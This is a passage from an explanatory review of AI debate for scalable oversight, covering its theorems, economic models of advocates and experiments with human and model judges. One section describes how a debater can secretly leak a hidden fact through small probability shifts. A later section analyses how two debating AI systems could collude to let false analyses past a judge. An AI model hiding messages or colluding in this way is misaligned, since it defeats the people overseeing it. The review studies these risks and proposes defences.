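The protocol therefore protects an honest Alice only when the argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each sub-claim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong. When ten sub-claims must all hold, ρ is 10. When the conclusion needs the support of a majority of studies and two thirds support it, ρ is only 4, however many studies there are. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that catching Bob late makes up for earlier losses.

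The main theorem shows that if Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and the argument is ρ-stable, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob. It also shows that for any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob, not vastly larger than Alice, who limits Alice's average earnings to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions that Alice answers correctly, so Alice earns most by being right. Only the first result requires stability. Without it, Bob can still beat false arguments, but the protocol will also reject some true ones.

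These guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the judge may get an individual question wrong. Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so training has to let Bob adapt to each Alice. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but nobody could run the procedure it uses to build Bob, because that procedure needs the true answers. The bound on Bob's size also contains the factor 2^(3q), which is 64 for two sub-claims per round and about a billion for ten, so Alice must split each claim into only a few parts.

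An earlier version of the paper had an error in the main theorem. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities, while the corrected version of July 2026 uses the unconditional probability that each sub-claim is wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error and became co-authors.

### How much the judge must read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) returned to unlimited debaters and measured how much a judge has to read. They count the bits (single zeros or ones) that the judge looks at in the question and the transcript together. The *debate query complexity* of a problem is the smallest number of bits that always suffices.

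Suppose a spreadsheet has a million cells, each holding one bit that follows from two other cells or inputs by a known rule. Alice fills in every cell, and Bob names one that she got wrong. The judge reads that cell's number, which takes 20 bits, then the bit in the cell and the two bits it depends on, for a total of 23. In general, for a computation with s such cells, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits, rounded up.

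The judge's work is also a computation, so Alice can write it out too and Bob can point to an error in it. This lets the researchers show that a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. They also show that the judge can't do much better, because a judge who reads k bits can reach at most 2^k different places. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, k must therefore be at least log₂ n. Letting the judge choose at random where to look saves at most about three bits.

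They conclude that about 20 queries are enough for a question of a million bits, however complex the problem. Their theorems support 20 as a minimum in that case, but the upper limit depends on the size of the computation and would be 43 with a trillion cells. That is still tiny, which helps explain why a council member might need to look at only one page of a traffic study. But the count excludes the work of finding the right page. Alice has to write out the entire computation, and Bob has to know where it goes wrong. Reading a bit is also much easier than judging a step of an argument. The researchers leave limited debaters and questions about human values as open problems.

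### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) covers the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate but replaces Bob's probabilities with a random check. Alice splits a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can end the debate and win by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the sub-claims. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, and Alice must defend it in the same way. After d rounds, a person judges the last sub-claim.

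Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on a question support some assumption, and she lists 66 that do. If her main claim is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least about a 26% chance of finding one she is wrong about. If Alice had listed only 50 papers, a single mistake could overturn the majority, and Bob's chance might be as low as 2%. Bob would then object that the argument is too sensitive.

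For other kinds of argument, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight. The weights in any set of sub-claims must add up to at least 1 if reversing that set would overturn the conclusion. Bob makes the total weight as small as this rule allows. That total is ρ, the same number as in prover-estimator debate, and mathematicians call it *fractional block sensitivity*. Bob picks each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all the false sub-claims would overturn it, so their weights add up to at least 1 and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

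Over d rounds, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that minimum is 1 in 64. An honest Alice never loses, so Bob and the judge can repeat the debate and reject the claim if Alice loses once. About 191 repetitions give a 95% chance of catching a false claim. If each claim splits into 99 parts, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 final sub-claims. Doubly efficient debate could reduce the number of questions people must answer to one, but the debaters would still have to work through all 970,299 sub-claims.

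This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in ways that matter for training and for single reviews. Its guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob needs to understand how the argument fits together, but doesn't need to know which parts are false.

The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better on the same argument. In the example with ρ = 4 and three rounds, Bob and the judge must put at least 58 questions between them to the human-judgement oracle to be right 95% of the time. The proof assumes that they can learn about human judgement only by asking the oracle. To get past this limit, theorists would need to know something about how people reach their judgements.

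### Correct verdicts and hidden aims

Even a protocol that always produces the right verdict leaves debaters some freedom to influence the judge on other questions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is, using only accurate statements, while choosing evidence that also suggests the owner neglected maintenance, which nobody asked the judge to decide.

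In the version of doubly efficient debate where Alice states a probability at each step, Alice can leak a hidden yes-or-no fact through those probabilities. Alice raises every probability by a small amount Δ if the fact is a yes and lowers every one by Δ if it is a no. As long as Δ is less than 1/(16d), where d is 150K rounded up, an honest Bob almost never has grounds to object, and Alice's chance of winning changes by less than 1.4 percentage points. The leaked information grows with Δ² times the number of steps, so with enough steps a reader of the transcript could work out the hidden fact.

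With K = 1, Δ must stay below 1/2,400, so Alice would need on the order of six million steps to reveal that one fact through this channel. But a debater that writes in ordinary language has far more ways to reveal information than a tiny change in a probability, because it can choose its examples, their order and its emphasis.

As a remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob also challenge the average error over the last W steps. Averaging exposes errors in a consistent direction because random errors tend to cancel out. With a window of 256 steps, Bob can catch a bias of 1/(16d), and Alice's chance of winning falls below 1%. However, the judge has to check the whole window, and the rule stops only this kind of signalling.

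For the council member, this means that an honest win on the 28 million figure would not make the rest of the exchange neutral. The residents' system could prove its figure using only examples that make one bus company look good.

### One system and a person who checks it

Chen and colleagues argue that using debate in practice would require two AI systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. They doubt that this is realistic and ask what a judge can do with a single prover. No method works for every computation that consults human judgement. If the result depends on every one of a thousand answers, for example, the judge has to check them all. But if the result would stay the same even with 5% of the answers wrong, a false result requires more than 5% wrong answers, and the judge can look for them with spot checks. The number of checks depends on that percentage, not on the length of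 the computation. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust in this way by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study one person reviewing one model's claim with no opponent, which is the situation of most readers of an AI analysis. Unlike the debate theorems, theirs allow the person to make mistakes. The person keeps a score that starts at 1 and checks some detail of the claim in each round. If a check fails, they reject the claim. After a pass, they divide the score by the highest probability that a false claim would pass that check, allowing for their own errors. They accept the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of accepting a false claim that they are willing to take. The theorem guarantees that the actual risk is at most δ, whatever the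 model outputs.

Their example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no speaker being in two places at once, and checks requirements drawn at random. If only one of 100 requirements fails, each check has a 1% chance of finding it. To reduce the risk of missing it to 5%, the organiser needs 299 checks, about three times the work of going through the list once. If an opponent found the clash and pointed to it, the organiser would need only one check.

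Every additional check also gives the person another chance to reject a correct claim by mistake. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, the schedule would have to pass 305 checks, and the guaranteed minimum chance of accepting a correct schedule would drop to about 0.2%.

Small checks work much better when each one is likely to expose an error. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check the product of two large tables of numbers. Multiplying the tables again correctly would expose any error, but the researchers assume that the person manages this only 94% of the time, which leaves about a 6% risk of missing one. A well-known shortcut catches a wrong product at least half the time. Repeating it for five rounds reduces the risk to about 3%, and the person still accepts a correct product at least 91% of the time. These figures depend on the researchers'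 assumptions about how hard each task is, which they didn't measure.

### What the theorems require of the judge and the task

The debate theorems treat the judge's answers as correct by definition. Doubly efficient debate allows for people who disagree, but if most of them misjudge a step in the same way, an honest debater will predict their mistaken answer and the judge's survey will confirm it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left open whether their results extend to a judge who is wrong about some questions. They also acknowledged that requiring debaters to predict human answers very accurately may be too strong an assumption.

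Even rare random errors would make the sensitivity protocol unreliable. It rejects a claim if Alice loses any of about 191 debates, which is safe only if an honest Alice never loses. If the judge gets 1% of the final questions wrong, an honest Alice will lose at least once about 85% of the time. The judge could tolerate a few losses, but would then need several hundred debates to tell an honest Alice, who loses 1% of debates, from a dishonest one, who may lose only 2.5%.

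The task also has to break into parts that a person can judge, with a rule for combining the answers that is agreed beforehand. In a cost-benefit analysis, the rule is to add up the benefits and subtract the costs. The stability of the analysis depends on how far the net benefit is from zero. Suppose the 28 million in time savings comes in equal amounts from 1,000 streets, and the saving on each street is either real or entirely false. At least 358 of the savings would have to be false to wipe out the net benefit of 10 million. ρ is then about 2.8, and if the net benefit has been wiped out, a critic who picks one street at random has at least a 36% chance of finding a false saving. If the net benefit were only 100,000, four false savings would be enough to wipe it out, so ρ would be 250 and the critic's chance could be as low as 0.4%.

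Long chains of reasoning are even harder for these protocols to handle, because one wrong step is enough to invalidate the conclusion. The long, honest arguments about physics in the trials with people would probably be too sensitive to single errors for these protocols to work.

When the final question in a debate concerns a value premise, such as "should losses to low-income drivers count double?", the theorems would still treat the person's answer as correct. Two council members who answer it differently are, in effect, two different oracles. Each could get a verdict that is reliable by their own standard, and the two verdicts could still conflict.

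## Economic models of advocates with opposed interests

The theorems about debate assume that each side does whatever wins the argument, but real parties care about the decision itself. They choose which evidence to look for and which to show, and they may do better by making a deal with each other. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied what a decision-maker can learn from such parties, which depends largely on whether the parties can lie.

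### Evidence that parties can hide but not fake

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) models parties who give a decision-maker verifiable information. They can leave things out but can't say anything false.

Suppose an independent assessor has graded a city's plan for a congestion charge from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The residents' system and the retailers' system have both seen the grade, but the council member hasn't. The residents want the council member to believe the grade is high, and the retailers want the council member to believe it is low. Either system can prove any true statement about the grade, such as "it is at least 2".

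A sceptical council member can learn the grade from the residents' system alone. If the grade is 5, the system will prove it. If the system doesn't prove a 5, the grade must be 4 or lower, so a system with a 4 does best to prove the 4. The same reasoning applies to 3 and 2, so silence means the grade is 1. But the council member has to know whether the system is arguing for a high or a low grade, and that it has access to the grade. Otherwise, the system might be silent only because it doesn't have the grade.

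A naive council member takes each statement at face value and assumes the average of the grades that remain possible. If the true grade is 2 and the residents' system proves that it is at least 2, the council member's estimate is 3.5. The retailers' system then proves that the grade is at most 2, and the estimate falls to 2. The retailers gain by proving the grade whenever the estimate is too high, and the residents gain by proving it whenever the estimate is too low, so the exchange can settle only on the right estimate, even though the council member ignores the parties' motives. This is why Milgrom and Roberts found that competition helps a naive judge when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, but not in general.

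The condition, as Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarise it in *Competition in Persuasion*, is that at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is. Two opponents can easily fail to meet it. Suppose a study shows that a tax on parking spaces in the centre would reduce traffic more cheaply than the charge. If the residents and the retailers own most of those spaces, neither system will mention the study.

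These models assume that nobody can fake evidence, which is doubtful when the advocates are AI systems. A language model can invent a study as easily as it can cite a real one, so a citation makes a claim verifiable only if someone checks it. The judge also has to understand the proof, and a statistical model of traffic is harder to understand than a grade.

### When the judge can't check anything

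*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies the opposite case, which economists call *cheap talk*, where the sender can say anything without penalty but can't prove it. It shows that a single informed party will divide the possible truths into ranges and reveal only which range the truth is in.

Suppose the council has to set a charge between 0 and 10, and every value is equally likely to be best for the city. The residents always want a charge 1 higher than the best one. If the council believed exact figures, the residents' system would add 1 to them. But the system can credibly say whether the best charge is below or above 3. The council will then choose the middle of that range, which is 1.5 or 6.5. If the best charge is exactly 3, the residents want 4, which is equally far from 1.5 and 6.5. They prefer 1.5 if the best charge is below 3 and 6.5 if it is above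 3, so their system has no reason to lie. If the residents wanted a charge at least 2.5 higher than the best one, the council would learn nothing from their system.

Krishna and Morgan, in *A Model of Expertise* (2001), added a second expert who speaks after the first. The second expert doesn't help if both are biased in the same direction, but hearing both is always worthwhile if their biases are opposed, and allowing a rebuttal can reveal the whole truth. Even with opposed biases, both experts want a higher charge when the city's best charge is higher, so their interests partly agree.

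Advocates in a yes-or-no dispute may have no such common ground. Suppose that, whatever the facts, the residents want the charge and the retailers oppose it, and that the council member can't check anything. The truth then affects neither what the two systems can say nor what their clients want. However the council member turns their statements into a decision, the systems face the same contest whether the charge is good or bad. If both play it as well as possible, the chance of a "yes" is the same in either case, so the council member learns nothing from the debate.

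Even when the advocates have opposed interests, the judge has to be able to check something, if only one page of a traffic study.

### When lies are possible but costly

Most disputes fall between these extremes. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (Vaccari, 2022) models parties who can lie, but bigger lies take more resources, as when a manager has to divert staff to fabricate data. It compares simple ways of consulting such parties. A party consulted alone always wastes resources on persuasion. Questioning several parties privately can produce honest reports, but only if they don't agree on a story beforehand. The only simple arrangement that always allows honesty and withstands collusion is to have parties with opposed interests speak publicly, one after the other.

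Suppose winning is worth 3 units to either side, and a side loses 1 unit for each million by which it misstates the net benefit of the charge. The residents' system reports first. If it reports a net benefit, the council member accepts the charge unless the retailers' system reports a loss of more than 3 million.

| True effect of the charge | What the retailers' system must misstate to win | Cost of the lie | Worth it? |
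|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 1 million | Just over 2 million | Just over 2 | Yes |
| Gain of 1 million | Just over 4 million | Just over 4 | No |

If the charge would lose money, the residents' system has no reason to report falsely, because the retailers' system would reply with an exaggerated report and the false one would fail. If the charge would make money, the retailers' system would lose more by telling the lie it needs than it could gain from it, so neither side lies. In Vaccari's terms, the first report sets the burden of proof that the second speaker must meet.

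The council member has to know the stakes, however. If winning is really worth 5 million to the retailers, their system can profitably defeat a charge that would produce a gain of 1 million. AI advocates can also write a false figure as easily as a true one. Without some penalty, such as losing the debate when a check fails, their exchange is cheap talk, and Vaccari notes that no arrangement is efficient when advocates can lie without consequence.

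### Why advocates may search harder than a neutral investigator

In the models so far, the parties already have their information. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, considered who would look for it. In their model, the decision-maker can't observe how hard anyone searches and can base pay only on the final decision.

Suppose a city has a congestion charge and can expand it, abolish it or leave it alone. A search for evidence in favour of expansion costs 1 and succeeds 40% of the time, as does a separate search for evidence in favour of abolition. The city makes a change only if the evidence it sees is all on one side.

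If one neutral investigator does both searches, the city has to offer the bonus for a change, because a bonus for leaving things alone would reward doing nothing. The investigator earns the bonus 40% of the time by searching on one side, and 48% of the time by searching on both, since exactly one search must succeed. The second search adds only eight percentage points because it sometimes finds evidence that cancels out the first. The bonus must be 12.5 to make the second search worth its cost of 1, so the city pays 6 on average for two searches that together cost 2.

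Hiring two advocates costs the city less than hiring one neutral investigator. Each advocate gets a bonus only if the decision goes its way, which happens 24% of the time if both search, and never if that advocate doesn't search. A bonus of about 4.2 is enough to make each of them search, and the city pays the two a total of 2 on average. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus tied to the decision would persuade the neutral investigator to do both searches. An investigator who found something on one side would also have a reason to stop there, or to hide anything found on the other side.

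This argument is weaker when a user asks an AI system to look for evidence on both sides, because the system needs no bonus and the user can inspect a log of its searches. But it does apply to training if developers reward a single reviewer whenever its report changes the verdict, since that gives the reviewer the same reason to search for evidence on only one side. It also applies to the people who pay for AI analysis, since the retailers will pay for searches that the residents would not.

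### What a party's silence reveals

An arbitrator can also investigate personally instead of relying on the parties. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) found that hearing the parties is strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from putting the burden of proof on the right side, so the arbitrator learns something even when neither side proves its case.

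As a simplified example, suppose the charge is equally likely to be good or bad for the city. The residents' system has the traffic data and finds proof of the truth 90% of the time, while the retailers' system finds it 30% of the time. Each shows only proof that helps its client. If the charge is good, neither system shows proof 10% of the time. If it is bad, neither does 70% of the time. So when neither system shows proof, the probability that the charge is bad is 87.5%.

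A council member who rejects the charge unless the residents' system proves its case is wrong 5% of the time. A neutral investigator who finds proof 60% of the time, the average of the two systems, has to guess in the other 40% of cases and so is wrong in 20% of all cases. If both systems found proof 60% of the time, hearing them would be no better than using the investigator. Shin (1997), an earlier version of the paper, likewise attributes the advantage to increasing returns: each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last.

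The council member can apply this rule without understanding traffic models, but needs to know who had access to the data. If the group that commissioned the analysis could easily have documented a claim and didn't, that should count against the claim.

### Rules for short debates

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) models a dispute over five equally important points, each of which favours one side. The listener should choose the side with at least three points but, like most judges, lacks time for every argument and can hear only two. The debaters know which side each point favours and can't lie. There are 32 possible combinations of points, and Glazer and Rubinstein counted how many lead to the wrong decision under different rules.

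| Format | Rule | Mistakes in 32 cases |
|---|---|---|
| One side makes two arguments | Any two points win | 10 |
| One side makes two arguments | Both points must come from 1, 2 and 3, or both from 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Both sides make one argument at the same time | The best possible rule | 5 |
| One side argues, then the other answers | The best possible rule | 3 |
| One side argues, then the other answers | The answer must come from the same group of points | 7 |

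Under the best rule, each opening argument has its own list of acceptable answers. The only acceptable answer to point 1 is point 2, and the only one to point 3 is point 4. All the points matter equally, but answering 1 with 3 or 3 with 1 loses, because a debater who doesn't give the expected answer probably can't give it.

People already seem to reason like this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students how to answer an argument that one television channel had better programmes on Tuesday. The students could cite an expert's report that the other channel was better on Wednesday, or one that it was better on Thursday. About 69% chose Wednesday, though the two reports were equally informative.

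These results give only weak support for debate. The best debate leads to one mistake fewer than the best rule for a single speaker, and its rule is too odd for most people to use. When Glazer and Rubinstein allowed only rules that refer to two natural groups of points, the best debate led to seven mistakes and a single speaker to only four.

They also mention a format that never leads to a mistake. One side names three points that it claims are in its favour, and the other wins by proving that one of them isn't. Nobody can refute the first side if it has three such points, but if it has fewer, at least one of its claims must be false. The listener has to check only one proof. This resembles how a critic attacks an AI analysis, and it works because the first side may make claims without proving them.

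### When competition hides information

The pharmaceutical example in *Competition in Persuasion* shows how rivals can leave people less informed. Two companies each sell a drug that works well for 20% of patients, and each can publish either a full test of its drug or nothing. Half of the customers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. The table gives each company's share of all customers.

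| | Company 2 publishes nothing | Company 2 publishes its test |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 publishes nothing** | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| **Company 1 publishes its test** | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each company sells more by publishing nothing, whatever its rival does, because a test drives away the patients for whom its drug would fail. Both therefore publish nothing, though both would do better if both published. Collusion between the companies would help the public in this case. If each company could test the other's drug, it would do so, and customers could learn everything.

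Gentzkow and Kamenica prove a general version. If each party, acting alone, can always bring about any possible outcome that is more informative, competition never leaves people with less information than collusion would. If some party can't, there are interests for which competition does leave people with less. For the council member, this means the retailers' system needs access to the traffic data and the residents' system needs the shops' sales figures. If each system can examine only its own side's records, both may withhold them.

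Their result also assumes that information is free to produce and that the parties disclose it at the same time. When parties take turns, one may hold back a helpful fact because it would provoke a damaging reply. The result further assumes that no party can bury the other's information under useless messages, and this assumption fits AI advocates worst. A system can write thousands of pages at very little cost, so a judge with limited time needs a cap on length.

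People in laboratory experiments also reveal less than the theory predicts. In *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021), two competing senders revealed more than a single sender did, and the receiver earned more, but the senders did not reveal everything.

### Collusion between opposed systems

Collusion between the two sides would undo most of these benefits. In a single debate where one side's gain is the other's loss, no deal can make both better off, but collusion becomes possible when the systems share an interest outside the debate.

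Suppose two systems each earn 1 for winning a debate and 0 for losing, and both gain another 0.01 whenever a false analysis gets past the judge. In a single debate, a critic that stays silent gives up 1 to gain 0.01. But if the systems meet repeatedly, they can take turns winning, so each wins about as often as before. After about 100 debates, the shared gains make up for the one win a critic gave up by staying silent.

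Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that designers can prevent collusion even between AI systems far more capable than people. He lists conditions that make collusion harder, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates them. A debate between two AI systems meets only some of these conditions.

| Condition that makes collusion harder | Does a two-system debate meet it? |
|---|---|
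| Many systems would have to take part | No |
| One defector is enough to ruin the plan | Yes, if the judge can recognise the flaw once a system points it out |
| The systems have different histories and opposed goals | Partly: their tasks are opposed, but both may run on the same model |
| The systems can communicate only through limited channels | Doubtful: each reads everything the other writes |
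| Each system makes one decision and can't observe much | Yes for fresh copies in a one-turn critique, but not for repeated debates |
| The systems don't share knowledge of their situation | Doubtful: both can usually tell that they are in a debate |

Drexler's remedy is to have many different systems propose and criticise answers, since any one critic could expose a deception. If ten critics each had an independent 90% chance of staying silent about a flaw, all ten would stay silent only 35% of the time. Ten copies of one model might all make the same choice, in which case the extra nine would add nothing. Drexler also points out that developers already have practical reasons to use varied critics, restrict communication and keep a model fixed from one problem to the next.

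One objection is that very capable systems may be able to collude without communicating. If each can predict how the other reasons, both may see that staying silent benefits them and expect the other to see it too. Copies of one model have an especially good reason to expect this. Systems don't need matching goals to collude, since both can gain from a deal unless their goals are exact opposites. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) adds that AI systems will probably have better tools for cooperation and so will cooperate more with each other than with people. It compares this with the US constitution, which works only because politicians have a limited ability to collude. Vaccari's result offers little reassurance here because it covers only agreements that the parties can't enforce, so it might not apply to systems that could verify each other's commitments.

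This objection only partly weakens Drexler's argument. Drexler disputes the claim that collusion is inevitable, and examples of systems that would collude don't show that every arrangement would fail. But his argument gives less support to debate between two copies of one model, as in the 2018 proposal and in cross-examination. Using different models makes collusion less likely, but one side may then be stronger or know things that the other can't find out.

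In the congestion dispute, a deal between the clients is a more ordinary danger than a conspiracy between their systems. The residents and the retailers might agree to exempt residents' cars and delivery vans, leaving commuters from outside the city to pay most of the charge. Both systems would then have a reason to say little about the commuters. A third system working for the commuters would point out the burden on them at once.

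## Experiments with human judges

The economic models assume a judge who reasons perfectly or makes only simple, predictable mistakes. Real readers get tired, skim, and start with their own opinions. Researchers have therefore run debates in front of human judges and counted how often the judges chose the right answer. Nearly all of these experiments offer two answers, one of them correct, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

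### Stories the judge has no time to read

The earliest of these experiments used reading comprehension, because a question about a long story is easy for someone who has read it and hard for someone who hasn't. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions on stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

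The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk. They had 90 seconds per question, enough to look through parts of the story but not to read it all. They answered some questions with the story alone, some with the story and excerpts, and some with the story, excerpts and arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and excerpts but no arguments.

One possible reason was that the two arguments never responded to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They also chose better judges, the top 16 of 32 freelancers in a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. With only the story and excerpts, the judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5%, and otherwise declined to answer. When they also saw both rounds of arguments,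 they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. Chance could explain the difference, but there was no sign that the arguments helped.

Michael and colleagues got a better result after they hid the story from the judge completely. Their debaters had read it and could show the judge quotations certified as genuine. Many were expert debaters because the team had hired about half of New York University's debate team, as Julian Michael recounted in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Judges were significantly more accurate after debates than after consultancy, and they needed less information. The comparison with less skilled AI debaters was also encouraging, since greater skill went with higher judge accuracy in debate and lower accuracy in consultancy. One would expect this pattern if a persuasive speaker can mislead judges when unopposed but helps them when someone equally persuasive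 can answer.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran similar tests with language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were, and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. In consultancy, more persuasive models made judges less accurate. But *Empirical Progress on Debate* notes that the model serving as judge sided with the consultant about 90% of the time, so the decline in consultancy partly reflects a judge that was unusually easy to persuade.

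Hiding the text from judges favours debate over consultancy. Suppose one passage settles the question, and the judge answers correctly after seeing it but guesses otherwise. In a debate, the honest side always shows the passage, so the judge is always right. A consultant shows it only when assigned the right answer, which is half the time, so the judge is right 75% of the time. Debate therefore raises accuracy by 25 points just by getting the passage shown, even if nobody makes an argument. Parrish and colleagues' judges could already see excerpts chosen by both sides, so they had this advantage without any debate.

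The council member in the congestion example is in between, because the traffic study is public but too long to read. The council member is more like Parrish and colleagues' judges than like someone forbidden to look at the study. The null results from those judges are therefore relevant to reviews of public documents, although a real critic could write more than 500 characters.

### Judges who already have an opinion

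Judges have no opinion about a story they haven't read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead chose a subject on which people disagree strongly. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. One was about whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. From 650 people surveyed, they selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work.

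GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the debaters and the consultant. It could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported the false side. The judges could question it over three rounds but couldn't open the sources. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), looked at weaker beliefs. Its five experiments with people had 507 participants in total. The researchers picked ten technologies and discoveries that many people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Each participant first said whether the thing existed, then chose between two more specific statements. About half began with the wrong general belief. In the main experiment, participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model,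 and chose again. Each side in the debate had three turns of up to 100 words.

In one debate, the false side had to argue that the United States had never restricted a supersonic passenger market, because no reliable supersonic aircraft existed. Its opponent replied that Concorde began commercial service in 1976.

The table shows how often judges were right before and after each exchange.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
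|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, all | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues, all | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| True general belief at the start | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| False general belief at the start | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Consultancy did the most harm to judges who started with the correct answer. They abandoned it in about half the sessions in which the consultant argued for a falsehood. Among the sceptics, accuracy was 4.7 points higher after debate than after consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

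Part of debate's ten-point lead over the other format may come from how the judges were selected. The debates came second, and only 51 of the 68 judges took part in them, chosen for thoughtful engagement and well-explained reasoning. Such people may get more out of any exchange.

Carro and colleagues gave each participant only one exchange, which avoids that problem. Of the 92 people in their main debate experiment, 19 changed from the wrong statement to the right one and four changed the other way. Of the 80 in consultancy, 16 changed to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while their accuracy fell slightly.

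The debate group's rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% probably overstates the effect of debate. The group started well below chance, which left plenty of room to improve, and its final accuracy was only about nine points above the consultancy group's. With groups this small, a gap of that size could easily be random. The groups also differed in how they took part, since consultancy judges could question the consultant and debate judges only read a transcript.

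Adding two other groups, who read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others, gives a better estimate. Among all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Fifty-eight people switched to the right statement and 25 switched away from it, a difference that would very rarely occur by chance. So a short debate seems to help people on such questions.

People who began with a false belief were still wrong more often than right after the debate, even though the opposing side could cite examples as well known as Concorde. It's also unclear how far the correction extends to related questions. When Carro and colleagues asked a separate group about a different aspect of the same technology, 58.4% answered correctly after the debate, compared with 50.6% before, a difference that could be due to chance.

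After a debate, judges' confidence only partly indicated whether they were right. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 were correct three quarters of the time, but they made up only 28% of all judgements. In the COVID-19 study, confidence matched accuracy better after debates than after consultancy, though very confident judges were still right less often than they thought.

### The same debates in front of language models

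Carro and colleagues also had language models judge their debates, and the results were much less consistent. Most models did well before reading anything, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

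To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed some models to hold a false view of the technology. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate, whereas people with false beliefs had moved toward the truth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro responded more like people did, and its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The results are hard to interpret because a model that sticks to its assigned belief may just be following instructions.

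Small models were also sensitive to the order of the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B, given no belief, was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. That would explain why model judges did better in the hidden-text experiments.

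Rahman and colleagues had more success with model judges given the background and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. GPT-4o with these profiles reached up to 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a profile. The researchers also tested 184 claims about climate change, but only with model judges. On both subjects, the models' accuracy fell sharply when a consultant argued for the wrong answer, but was steadier with debate.

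### Debate compared with trusting the system

In most of these studies the consultant is wrong half the time, which would be a very poor record for a real AI system. A reader who knows that a system is usually right can simply believe it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues argue in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) that this option may explain an influential earlier success. Bowman and colleagues had reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) that people who could chat with a model answered hard questions better than people alone or the model alone. The experiment did not include a debate, but its result suggested that ordinary people could get the truth from an unreliable model by questioning it.

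Recchia and colleagues reviewed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people who reached the right answer had taken fewer turns with the model (4.5 on average) than people who reached the wrong one (5.6). Accuracy was highest among people who didn't question the model at all. They concluded that many participants probably gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

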